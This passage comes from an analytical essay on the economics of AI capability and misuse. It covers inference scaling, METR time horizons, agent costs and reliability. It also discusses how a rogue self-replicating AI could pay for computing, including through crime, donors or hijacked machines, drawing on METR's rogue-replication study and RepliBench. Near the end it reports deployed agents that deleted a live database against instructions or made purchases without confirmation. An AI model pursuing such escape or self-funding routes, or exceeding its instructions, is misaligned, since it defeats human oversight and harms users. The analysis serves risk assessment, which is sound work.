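Ord accepts this point and adds that the shift to inference could make such misuse easier. If developers can improve a model only by training it for longer, only the few models with the most training will be good enough to help with a difficult weapon. If extra inference also improves performance, somebody can make up part of the difference by running a weaker model for longer. There are many more of these weaker models, and people can download some of them. Ord cites research by Epoch AI which suggests that multiplying the inference on a task by ten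 can help as much as multiplying pre-training by three to ten. With a hundred times as much inference, a model might therefore match one that had 9 to 100 times as much pre-training.

Running costs, unlike training costs, can also vary from task to task. Ord gives the example of spending 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on a simpler one. An attacker could likewise use a cheap setting for most of a project and pay for a great deal of inference only at the few steps where the model gets stuck. So the development that protects people from large-scale misuse could also make them less safe from small-scale misuse.

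Extra inference helps only up to a point, and according to Ord it helps most where somebody can check the answer objectively, as in mathematics and programming. Someone trying to break into a computer can usually tell at once whether a method has worked, but someone who asks a model how to make a pathogen more contagious can't test the answers without a laboratory experiment, and may not be able to tell the best of 100 from the worst. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that such a person would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

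A weapon also shouldn't be counted as a single use, because making one is a long project with many steps that can go wrong, and somebody relying on a model might ask it hundreds of questions. Even so, 500 questions at $100 each would cost only $50,000. A lack of skill or materials seems much more likely than the price of inference to stop such a project.

### Dangerous abilities inside useful products

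Concorde was a separate product, so each airline could decide whether to buy it, and most decided not to. Customers usually don't make a separate decision about whether to buy a dangerous AI ability. They buy a general model to write software, answer questions and summarize documents, and the dangerous abilities come with it.

It is hard to separate the two because they are often the same skill. A model that can find a security flaw for a programmer who wants to fix it can find the flaw for a thief. A model that explains to a student how a virus infects a cell knows some of what a biological attacker would want to know. A developer who makes a model better at programming, because customers will pay for that, probably makes it better at breaking into computers too. (Economists call goods that come out of the same process joint products. A farmer who raises sheep for wool also gets mutton,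 whatever the price of mutton happens to be.)

When criminals use a general-purpose model, ordinary customers have already paid nearly all of its fixed cost. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on a model that then does ten billion tasks, so that each task has to contribute 20 cents. If one task in a million is criminal, the 10,000 criminal tasks contribute $2,000 in total. If criminals had to fund the same model themselves for only those tasks, they would pay $200,000 per task before inference, which no criminal would do. Cost would therefore be a very effective barrier if somebody had to develop dangerous abilities separately from the ones ordinary customers pay for.

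For the same reason, commercial success makes the danger grow faster. Useful features bring in customers, whose money pays for a more capable model, and that model is again available to anyone who can pay for a task.

But a developer can decide separately about the dangerous abilities, even if the customer doesn't. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, watch for suspicious use, give some abilities only to customers it has checked, or hold the model back altogether. Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5.2 are an attempt to sell the useful abilities without the dangerous ones. These decisions are about risk rather than cost, so they support the view that cost is not what protects people here.

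Safeguards like these are much less effective for open-weight models. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and the developer can't see what the model is doing on someone else's machine. If the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, as Kapoor and Narayanan say, most abilities will be available without effective safeguards fairly soon after they first appear.

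A better reason to doubt that bundling makes the cost barrier illusory is that it removes only the attacker's share of the model's fixed cost, not the marginal cost of each harmful task. Ord's argument is about marginal cost, so it is as strong as before for harms that need millions of tasks. Attackers also have other fixed costs. A fraudster needs software to manage victims and a way to move money, and whether the business makes a profit depends on what each attack costs and brings in. Bundling mostly adds to the danger from attackers who need few tasks or value each one highly.

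### An AI that has to pay its own way

In all of these arguments, somebody is willing to pay. A government pays for a weapon, an attacker pays for a few tasks, or ordinary customers cover the cost of developing the model. An AI system that escaped from its developer's control might have no one to pay for it. It would need chips to run on, and if it had to rent them, it would have to sell something for more than the rent, as a business does.

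METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, examined this danger in 2024 under the name "rogue replication." In its scenario, copies of a model run without human control, make money, and use it to obtain more computing power and make more copies. METR found no decisive barrier to the copies becoming very numerous. The income it considered came largely from crime. For example, if the copies captured 5 percent of the revenue from email scams that trick companies into sending payments, they would earn well over $100 million a year. The analysis was about what future agents might do, and models were much weaker at the time.

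Such a system can grow only if the agent earns more on each machine than the machine costs to rent. Suppose that one machine with eight chips is enough to run the agent and that each chip rents for $2 an hour, or $11,520 per machine for a 30-day month. If the agent earns $15,000 a month on each machine and spends it all on renting machines, their number grows by a factor of 1.3 each month (15,000/11,520), and 100 machines become about 2,400 within a year. If it earns only $10,000 a month on each, the factor is 0.87, and only about 18 machines are left after a year. A fairly small difference in income therefore determines whether the number of machines grows rapidly or shrinks towards zero.

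A rogue agent would struggle to stay above that line by doing honest work. Customers who can rent the same model from an ordinary company have no reason to pay a rogue copy more. Competition among the hosts of open-weight models already keeps prices close to the cost of computing, so a rogue agent that matched those prices would earn little more than its rent. It might earn more for a while by posing as a human freelancer and charging human rates, but those rates would also fall as more people learned that a model could do the work.

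A rogue agent would face less of this competition in crime, because companies train their models to refuse such work. But human criminals can use open-weight models too, and have advantages a rogue agent lacks, such as bank accounts and friends who can collect cash.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has tested some of the necessary skills with a set of tests called RepliBench. It divides the problem into four abilities a model would need, including obtaining its own weights, setting itself up on new machines, and acquiring money or computing power. In 2025 the best models could rent computing power from cloud companies in these tests, but they struggled with the identity checks that banks and other firms use.

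In a small experiment in 2025, Anthropic had its Claude model run a shop in the company's office for about a month, setting prices and ordering stock. The shop lost money, partly because Claude gave too many discounts and sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. A later version, with newer models and better software, mostly stopped losing money. But the customers were Anthropic's own employees and Anthropic paid for the computing, so the shop did not operate under normal market conditions. Models have improved so much since then that the early losses are little guide to what an agent could earn in late 2026. Competition and identity checks are probably now larger obstacles than a lack of skill.

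The economic filter seems to apply to an AI system that has to support itself honestly, and such a system is the best counterexample to the claim that the cost barrier is illusory. Falling computing prices would not help it much, because its competitors would pay less too.

But a rogue agent may not need to earn money to keep running. Someone who sympathized with it or hoped to use it could pay for its computing power. It could also break into other people's computers and run there, which is presumably why RepliBench treats money and computing power as alternatives. Stolen computing power costs the thief almost nothing, so an agent that couldn't earn enough to rent computers could keep running until the machines' owner noticed and shut them down.

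## Are the most capable AI agents becoming more expensive relative to people?

The price of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly, but the newest agents use far more computing than older models did. According to Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the number of parameters in leading models grew about 4,000-fold over seven years, and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. Even very large efficiency gains might not offset this growth.

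Rising costs don't necessarily make agents less competitive with people, because the tasks agents complete have also become longer. If the cost of running the best agent triples each year, but so does the time a person would need for the tasks it completes, the agent's cost relative to a person's stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the length of the tasks, the best agents become less and less worth using. Ord compares this second case to Formula 1 racing, which shows what cars can do but not what is practical to drive.

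### How METR measures task length

Most of this dispute is about data from METR, the nonprofit that also studied rogue replication. An agent's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. The agent is usually several times faster than the person on the tasks it completes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method, which uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest tasks, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes about three seconds. One of the longer ones, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

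METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and researchers estimated the times for 21 others. Each agent then tried each task about eight times. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted the equation

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the agent's time horizon. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β determines how sharply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero, so p is 50 percent.

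OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds, compared with 110 minutes for o3. The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, Rein, a METR researcher, said that a doubling time of four months seemed to fit models since 2024 better, though he was not very confident.

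The method works less well for the newest models. In May 2026, METR warned on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its results, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### Why METR's total spending does not settle the question

Ord asked METR for its cost data, expecting to plot each model's cost against its release date. METR told him it wasn't that simple, because its time horizons are meant to show the best a model can do at any price. METR therefore keeps spending until more computing stops helping, and often well beyond that point. If a model reaches its best result with $5 of computing and METR lets it use $50, the recorded cost is ten times what the result required.

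Rein said METR had been limiting agents to about 8 million tokens per task. For the longer tasks, this cost roughly a tenth as much as paying a suitable expert, or less, so METR was not yet very worried about cost. But Rein expected very long tasks to become expensive, because models were getting better at using extra computing power.

### Ord's hourly costs

Ord turned to a chart that METR had published with its results for GPT-5. It shows the time horizon that each of several models reaches as the spending limit per task goes up. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon in human hours. If C is the cost and H is the horizon, the hourly cost is r = C/H, so

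log H = log C − log r

Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. Lines for lower hourly costs are further to the left. For each model, Ord drew the leftmost of these lines that touches the model's curve. The model is cheapest per hour of human work at the point where they touch, which he calls the "sweet spot."

At their most cost-efficient, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with at least $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

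Beyond the sweet spot, each increase in the horizon costs proportionally more, so the hourly cost rises. Ord also marked a saturation point, where spending 10 percent more lengthens the horizon by only 1 percent, though he says this cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Grok 4's cost rose from $0.40 to $13 an hour by the time its horizon began to level off. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. At that rate, a task that an engineer would do for $180 costs $525, and o3 would fail half the time.

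This happens to every model pushed towards its limit, so it doesn't show that newer models are worse value than older ones. To test whether they are, Ord compared the models with each other and found that those with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. He called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concluded that practical use of AI agents would fall increasingly far behind METR's trend.

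Ord warned against relying on the comparison with human wages, because the true costs of OpenAI's reasoning models could be several times lower than estimated. He was puzzled that they cost so much more than the other models, and noticed that METR had apparently estimated their prices from those of the older o1. He also acknowledged that he had data on only a few models and had judged the trend by eye instead of calculating it.

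### Longer tasks and less efficient work

Greenblatt argues in *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use more compute* that the cost of running an agent can rise for two reasons. The agent may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or it may be using more compute on tasks that would take a person the same amount of work. Only the second makes the agent more expensive relative to a person.

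Greenblatt expects the cost of using a typical model to grow at first much as it does for a person, with a task twice as long costing about twice as much. Past a certain length, tasks become hard for the model, and extra computing helps less and less. With a better model, cost stays proportional to length for longer tasks. He drew his curves from invented data, so they illustrate a hypothesis about what happened and aren't evidence for it.

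Greenblatt suggests that on tasks with easily checked answers, eight times as much computing might double a model's horizon. Each doubling would then quadruple the agent's cost of doing an hour of human work. An agent that started at 3 percent of human cost would reach 12 percent after one doubling, 48 percent after two and 192 percent after three. Improvement that depended on this kind of spending would soon make agents more expensive than people, while improvement from better models could continue.

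Greenblatt suspected that most of the progress in 2025 was sustainable, with some exceptions, such as the AI systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, on the blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, takes the same position. A more detailed reply to Ord, published on the same blog in 2026, tests that position with METR's data.

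### Cost ratios in METR's data

The reply uses the individual runs behind METR's results. For each model, it compares the estimated computing cost of successful runs with what a person would have cost, using tasks 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as the model's horizon. For recent leading models, the computing cost was roughly 3 percent of the human cost. This ratio showed no upward trend from one generation to the next, even though horizons had grown from minutes to hours.

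The reply also asks how fast horizons would have grown if customers had refused to pay more than a small share of a human's price. It calculates the longest task for which

p(success) × p(affordable, given success) ≥ 50%

With a limit of 1/32 of human cost, for example, an agent replacing a $120-an-hour engineer could spend $3.75 for each hour of the engineer's work. The horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months across all the spending limits, from no limit down to 1/32.

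A strict limit still causes some delay. If it halves the horizon, customers wait one doubling time, or about three months, for an affordable agent to do what the best agent can do now. But if both horizons double at the same rate, the wait stays at about three months, contrary to Ord's prediction that the lag would keep growing.

### What went wrong with the hourly figures

The reply also explains why Ord's numbers were so much higher. METR's chart has a spending limit for each task, and a run that reaches the limit unfinished counts as a failure. Raising the limit lets an agent finish some very long tasks. These successes raise its 50 percent horizon, because METR fits one curve to all the tasks, but the horizon is still much shorter than the tasks that needed the extra money. Ord divides the high limit by this shorter horizon, which gives a higher cost per hour.

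In the reply's data, the median cost of a successful GPT-5 run on a task of one to two hours was $1.29, but the chart shows a horizon in that range only when the spending limit is more than $10. For a 90-minute task, the first figure works out to $0.86 an hour and the second to at least $6.67. Beyond $10, most of the increase in GPT-5's horizon came from tasks that take people four to 16 hours, and someone with a 90-minute job doesn't have to pay for those.

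With the reply's prices, Ord's method gives costs of $5 to $59 an hour for various models, which is 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful runs near each model's horizon. The error varies so much between models that it could easily create a trend or hide one.

Prices probably explain another large part of the disagreement. On the chart Ord used, GPT-5 needed a limit of about $240 to reach a two-hour horizon (two hours at $120 an hour). In the reply's data, it needed a limit of only around $10. METR had updated its estimates in the meantime, but the old chart also priced GPT-5 as if it were o1, a particularly expensive model.

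The median may understate the cost a little, because a customer who set the limit at $1.29 would cut off half of the runs that were going to succeed. The right budget for a 90-minute task is therefore higher than the reply's figure, though probably much lower than Ord's.

### How well the reply holds up

The reply's main figures leave out failed runs, but at the 50 percent horizon an agent fails as often as it succeeds. Counting one failure for every success would raise the agent's cost from 3 percent to about 6 percent of a human's. When the reply included failures, the cost ratios rose noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but changed little for most other models.

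Trying again doesn't always help, however. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For many tasks, then, the customer still pays a person. Suppose a company tries the agent once and hires an engineer whenever it fails. The company pays 3 percent of the human price for the attempt plus, half the time, the full human price, for an average of 53 percent. If the agent's price doubled, the average would rise only to 56 percent.

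Checking an agent's work can cost more than running the agent. If an engineer needs half an hour to check whether the agent did a two-hour task correctly, that adds another 25 percent of what it would cost for the engineer to do the task, bringing the total to 78 percent. At these prices, the agent's failure rate and the cost of detecting failures matter much more than the cost of running it.

The reply's price estimates are rough, but they probably don't understate what the agents cost. For most runs the data include only the total number of tokens, so the reply assumes that the model read half of them and wrote the other half. But agents mostly read, which is cheaper than writing. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, an even split would average $30 per million tokens, while a split with 95 percent reading would average $12, even before the discount for repeated text. The reply also found its estimates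 reasonably close to METR's exact costs for a few tasks.

A bigger problem is that METR compared agents with professionals who were new to each project. In a small test on METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If both earn the same hourly wage, an agent that costs 6 percent as much as a contractor, including failures, costs 30 to 108 percent as much as a maintainer. A company with experienced staff might therefore save very little. This affects the level of the cost ratio more than its trend, because the same correction would apply to old and new models.

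METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the set, and METR later found that they did substantially worse when it judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay argued that engineers spend much of their time working out what the task really is, and that an agent without this knowledge may use many tokens on wrong approaches. Costs could then start to rise steeply on shorter tasks than they do in METR's tests.

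*How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models of 2025 fell. Ord's analysis and the reply both depend heavily on these tasks.

Ord commented on a draft of the reply. In an online discussion of his essay, he said his data were enough to raise the question but not to really answer it. Epoch AI adds that every model he considered was among the best available when it came out, so his analysis leaves out how much cheaper the same ability becomes later.

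Some evidence from outside METR's data supports Ord. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models rose even though the tests stayed the same each year. The human work needed to answer those questions had not grown, so longer tasks can't explain the increase. OpenAI's expensive o3 run on the ARC-AGI puzzles is an extreme example, because a person can usually solve each puzzle in minutes. Companies can therefore get a record score by spending far more than a person would cost, but the reply shows that most of the growth in time horizons did not depend on such spending.

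### When the budget runs to thousands of dollars

In July 2026, METR published a measure that builds in cost. According to METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026), agents tend to get better results than people on a small budget and worse results on a large one. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which their results are equal.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Contributors had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR used interviews and an AI model's estimates of the work involved to calculate that people needed about 16 hours for each further 1 percent improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each.

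GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 improved the most, by about 1.5 percent. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced an improvement of about 4 percent.

These results depend heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon | GPT-5.5's expenditure horizon |
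|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A customer may have reason to stop at $3,300 rather than run an agent ten times for $1,000 each, even if the first $1,000 is good value. METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run mostly finds the same ones as the first. People are slower, but they can find more kinds of improvement.

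On this kind of problem, Ord's concern seems justified for any given model, because past a few thousand dollars the agent becomes more expensive than a person for the same result. But experiments, rather than inference, accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to 32 expensive chips, which the agents probably used inefficiently. METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have changed the expenditure horizons much.

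The newer models did better than the older ones, and stronger models have come out since. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which were available soon afterward. METR (2026), a survey of ways to measure AI ability, quotes a finding by McFadyen and colleagues that new generations improve mainly by doing more tasks, and doing them more reliably, rather than by doing the same tasks with less computing. If that continues, the budget at which people overtake agents should keep rising. Agents may eventually be better at every budget, in which case the expenditure horizon would have no finite value.

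### Which tasks are cheap

The evidence favors the reply for well-specified software tasks that take a person up to several hours. Agents do these tasks for a small fraction of what a contractor would cost, and there is no good evidence that the fraction is growing. Ord's analysis better describes what happens when someone pushes a model far beyond the tasks it does well. There is still too little data to say much about the cost ratio for projects that would take a person weeks or months.

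AI agents can do some harmful work cheaply compared with people. METR's tasks include cybersecurity, and checking whether a break-in has worked costs an attacker little. An attacker in an unfamiliar network is also more like METR's contractors than the engineers who maintain the system, so the lower cost ratio, which comes from the comparison with contractors, is more relevant. Developing a new weapon is more like the NanoGPT problem, because it takes long research in which most ideas fail and each experiment costs money.

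The reply acknowledges that people might use an agent for secret or physically dangerous work even where it costs more than a person. A criminal who hires an expert has to pay for the expert's time and also risks the expert going to the police.

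## How reliable must a harmful system be?

In METR's data, the computing for a successful run costs about 3 percent of what a contractor charges, but only for tasks near the agent's time horizon. On much longer tasks, most runs fail. Whether the agent is still worth using depends on how much damage a failure does and whether the user can try again. For a criminal, failure is often less damaging and trying again is often easier than for a hospital, though not always.

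### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model of how success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. Its chance of success then halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, which Ord calls the agent's half-life by analogy with radioactive decay. For a task of length t and a half-life h,

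p = 2^(−t/h)

The half-life is therefore the same as METR's time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50 percent chance of doing Monday's work and a 25 percent chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The chance of success would fall this way if a task were a chain of small steps that all had to go right, and if the agent rarely recovered from a mistake.

In this model, an agent is highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its half-life. It reaches 80 percent success on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, 90 percent on tasks a seventh as long, and 99 percent on tasks a seventieth as long. An agent with a half-life of ten hours would therefore reach 99 percent only on tasks that take a person less than nine minutes. Ord used the seven-month doubling time to estimate that agents would reach 99 percent success at any given task length about four years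 after reaching 50 percent.

### What a success costs

Let r be the cost of one attempt as a share of what a person would charge for the task. The cost per success, as a share of the human price, is then

r / p = r · 2^(t/h)

Each additional half-life of length doubles this share. The table uses r = 3 percent.

| Task length in half-lives | Chance that one attempt works | Cost per success, as a share of human cost |
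|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 6% |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 12% |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 48% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 96% |
| 6 | 1 in 64 | 192% |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 768% |

At four half-lives, the agent fails 15 times out of 16 but still costs half as much as a person. This assumes that failures do no damage and that the user can recognize them for free. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the full cost also includes reviewing attempts and recovering from failed ones.

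*On economics of a s i agents*, a forum essay from early 2026, uses Ord's model for a rough cost calculation. It assumes a half-life of five hours, a human wage of $150 an hour, and computing costs of $17.60 for each hour the task would take a person. The agent then costs more than the person on tasks longer than about 16 hours. A 40-hour task takes the agent 256 attempts on average and costs 30 times as much as hiring a person.

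Cheaper computing can raise this limit, but over several years longer half-lives matter more. In the essay's model, the price only multiplies the cost, while the half-life is in the exponent. A tenfold price cut raises the limit from about 16 hours to 32, and prices have been falling by about that much every year or two. A second tenfold cut would add only another 17 hours, whereas every doubling of the half-life doubles the limit. The essay's claim that cheaper computing can hardly move the limit is therefore somewhat exaggerated.

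### How well the model fits newer agents

Ord's half-life model predicts that an agent's 80 percent horizon is about a third of its 50 percent horizon. Kwa and colleagues had found a larger gap, with 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter. The gap was larger still for Claude Opus 4.6, the top model in METR's data in March 2026. Its 50 percent horizon was 12 hours, from which the half-life model predicts an 80 percent horizon of nearly four hours, but its measured 80 percent horizon was only a little over one hour.

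Part of the misfit arises because models occasionally fail very easy tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated the horizons as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, and got nine hours and just over two hours, a ratio closer to Ord's. But a user who needs near-perfect reliability can't ignore those failures.

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a model that has one more parameter, κ:

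p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is Ord's model, in which the chance of failing in the next minute stays constant. If κ is below 1, that chance falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. This convinced Ord to give up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

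Lowering κ from 1 to 0.7 helps people who can retry but hurts people who can't risk a failure. A task four times as long as the horizon succeeds about one time in six instead of one in 16, so a success costs 19 percent of the human price instead of 48 percent. But an agent with a ten-hour horizon reaches 99 percent reliability only on tasks of up to about a minute and a half, instead of nearly nine minutes. Nobody has measured 99 percent horizons directly. METR doesn't report them because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and Ord calls them "deeply uncertain."

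The failure rate may not fall during a task, though. If some tasks are easier for an agent than others, and the rate is constant within each task, the long tasks that the agent completes will mostly be easy ones. Average success would then fall more slowly with length than the half-life model predicts. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that success curves like METR's can't rule it out. Zhao also compared repeated runs of the same tasks and found no evidence that the rate falls within a task. For some leading models the rate seemed to rise, but only under assumptions that the data can't confirm.

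One of those assumptions is that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task with the same steps. This did not hold when Zhao tested it on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, using chains of arithmetic. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when it had 48.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, also found that agents did worse later in a run. Across nine models on artificial tasks, accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of long runs to 44 percent in the last third. Most of these models were small or old, so the result is weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026. The half-life model is probably still good enough for rough estimates on tasks near the horizon, but not for very high reliability or for tasks many times longer.

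The forum essay added a version with κ = 0.7 after Ord pointed out Hamilton's work. In that version, the limit rises from about 16 hours to 24, and the 40-hour task costs 2.3 times as much as a person instead of 30 times. This weakens the claim about prices, because a tenfold price cut would now raise the limit to about 70 hours.

Ord had also suggested that the cost of checking might matter more than the cost of computing, and the essay's numbers support this. If checking each attempt takes a person a fifth of the task's length, it costs $30 per hour of work, compared with $17.60 for computing. The limit drops to about 10 hours, and even free computing would raise it only to about 17. The essay leaves out misuse, but a wrongdoer who can see for free whether an attempt worked doesn't face this lower limit.

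### Fifty attempts

If each attempt at a task has a 1 in 16 chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 works is

1 − (15/16)^50 ≈ 96%

If each attempt costs 3 percent of what it costs to hire a person, all 50 attempts would cost one and a half times as much as hiring the person. A criminal who has nobody to hire may accept that cost.

But attempts at the same task are not independent, as METR's results for GPT-5 show. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that in METR's data, an agent's runs on a task all had the same result in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the runs had been independent. Runs may share a difficult task or a badly worded prompt, so *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends testing for such links before treating runs as independent.

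This can greatly reduce the value of retrying. Suppose an agent has a 25 percent chance at a quarter of all tasks and no chance at the rest. It succeeds 1 time in 16 on average, but the chance that at least one of 50 attempts at a randomly chosen task succeeds is only about 25 percent. It would be 96 percent if the agent had a 1 in 16 chance at every task. This is a bigger obstacle for someone who wants to break into one particular network than for a criminal who doesn't care who the victim is and can give up on a hopeless case to try another.

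*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.9 percent of the tasks but succeeded all 20 times on only 17.6 percent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 86.8 and 22.0 percent. Claude Opus 5 was the most dependable, succeeding all 20 times on 47.5 percent of the tasks. So the best model depends on whether a user needs one success or needs every attempt to succeed.

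GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3 percent of single attempts, and on 46.9 percent of the tasks it succeeded in all 20 attempts. If it had a 58.3 percent chance on every task and its runs were independent, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row. Most tasks must therefore have been either easy or very hard for it, and retrying helps little with either.

### Who bears the cost of a failure

The deployment condition gives the lowest success rate at which a system is worth using. Leaving out the fixed cost, the condition becomes

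p > (A + c + L) / (v + L)

If the loss L is much larger than the value v, the required p is close to 1. If L is close to zero, p can be tiny as long as v is much larger than the cost of an attempt. The numbers in the table are invented, and A is zero for the two criminals because they have no other way to do the job.

| User | Value of a success (v) | Loss from a failure (L) | Cost of an attempt (c) | Best alternative (A) | Required success rate |
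|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital entering a drug order | $50 | $20,000 | $1 | $20 | 99.86% |
| Fraudster writing to a victim | $2,000 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0 | 0.03% |
| Intruder in a company network | $1 million | $200,000 | $500 | $0 | 17% |

A hospital can't make up for a wrong order by getting the next one right. Because such work has to succeed for every patient, *CHI-Bench* (2026), a set of healthcare tests, counts how often an agent succeeds in all of three tries. Requirements are even stricter for airlines, where the US regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow adoption is most convincing for uses like these.

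The fraudster loses almost nothing when someone ignores a message and can write to someone else. An agent that fails 999 times out of 1,000 would still be profitable at these prices. The main exception to these low losses is a failure that leads a bank or the police to the fraudster's accounts, which could end the operation.

For the intruder, the danger is that a failed attempt alerts the defenders. Let d be the chance that a failure gets the intruder shut out for good. If attempts are otherwise independent, the chance of eventually getting in is

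p / (p + (1 − p)·d)

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1/16, an intruder's chance of succeeding before being noticed is 87 percent if defenders notice one failure in 100, 40 percent if they notice one in ten, and 12 percent if they notice half. Good monitoring therefore forces an intruder to use a more reliable system. It helps less against an intruder who is willing to break into any of a thousand companies, and it doesn't help at all while the intruder is looking for flaws in a private copy of the software.

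A mistake may injure a weapon-maker, and ordering the wrong material may attract the police. Many mistakes are also hard to notice, and an unreliable model is much less useful when its user cannot catch them early. Suppose a project has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time. If nobody can tell whether a step worked until the end, the project succeeds 12 percent of the time. If the user can check each step at once and repeat it if it failed, the project takes about 22 steps on average, including repeats, compared with 20 for a perfect model.

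Lawful users benefit from such checks too. A programmer with automatic tests can run an agent ten times and keep the version that passes, at little more risk than the fraudster takes. But a government spy who must not be discovered may need a system nearly as reliable as the hospital's. Wrongdoers have the advantage mainly when their failures are obvious and have minor consequences, or when somebody else suffers the damage, so the need for reliability probably hinders secret or physical attacks more than mass fraud.

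### Whether agents are becoming more reliable

Agents reliable enough for hospitals would also be reliable enough for a careful intruder. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that agents' reliability has so far improved more slowly than their average success rate. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general research tasks and simulated customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and made some of the agents' tools fail.

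Overall reliability improved only a little over those two years. Agents that could do a task often failed when they tried it again, and many did worse when the request was reworded, although they handled broken tools well. Newer models were better at estimating how often they would be right, but on the research tasks they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. A hospital that wants to send only the doubtful cases to a doctor needs that second ability.

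The tests were fairly narrow, with one agent setup for each kind of task and only 26 customer-service tasks. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the study, had already argued that reliability lags behind capability. Newer models look somewhat more reliable in the business tests, where Opus 5 and Astra each succeeded 20 times in a row on nearly half the tasks. But each failed at least once on the rest, which is far short of the reliability aviation requires.

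### Unreliable systems in use

A high bar for reliability protects people only if the company that deploys the system respects it. Rabanser and colleagues list several cases in which agents failed after deployment, including the following three, which did not require a malicious user. An assistant from Replit, a company that makes programming tools, deleted a customer's live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without asking the user to confirm. A New York City government chatbot gave businesses advice that would have led them to break the law.

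An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time can be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work before it takes effect. Without that review, one task in ten goes wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that the most common violation in their customer service tests was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Newer models broke the rules less often, and serious violations were rare.

Cheaper computing could make companies less careful. At $0.05 per step, a price considered in the forum essay, an attempt at a ten-hour task would cost $40, much less than an hour of an engineer's time. A company may then let the agent retry on its own and check only the final result, but a good final result doesn't undo harm done by earlier failed attempts.

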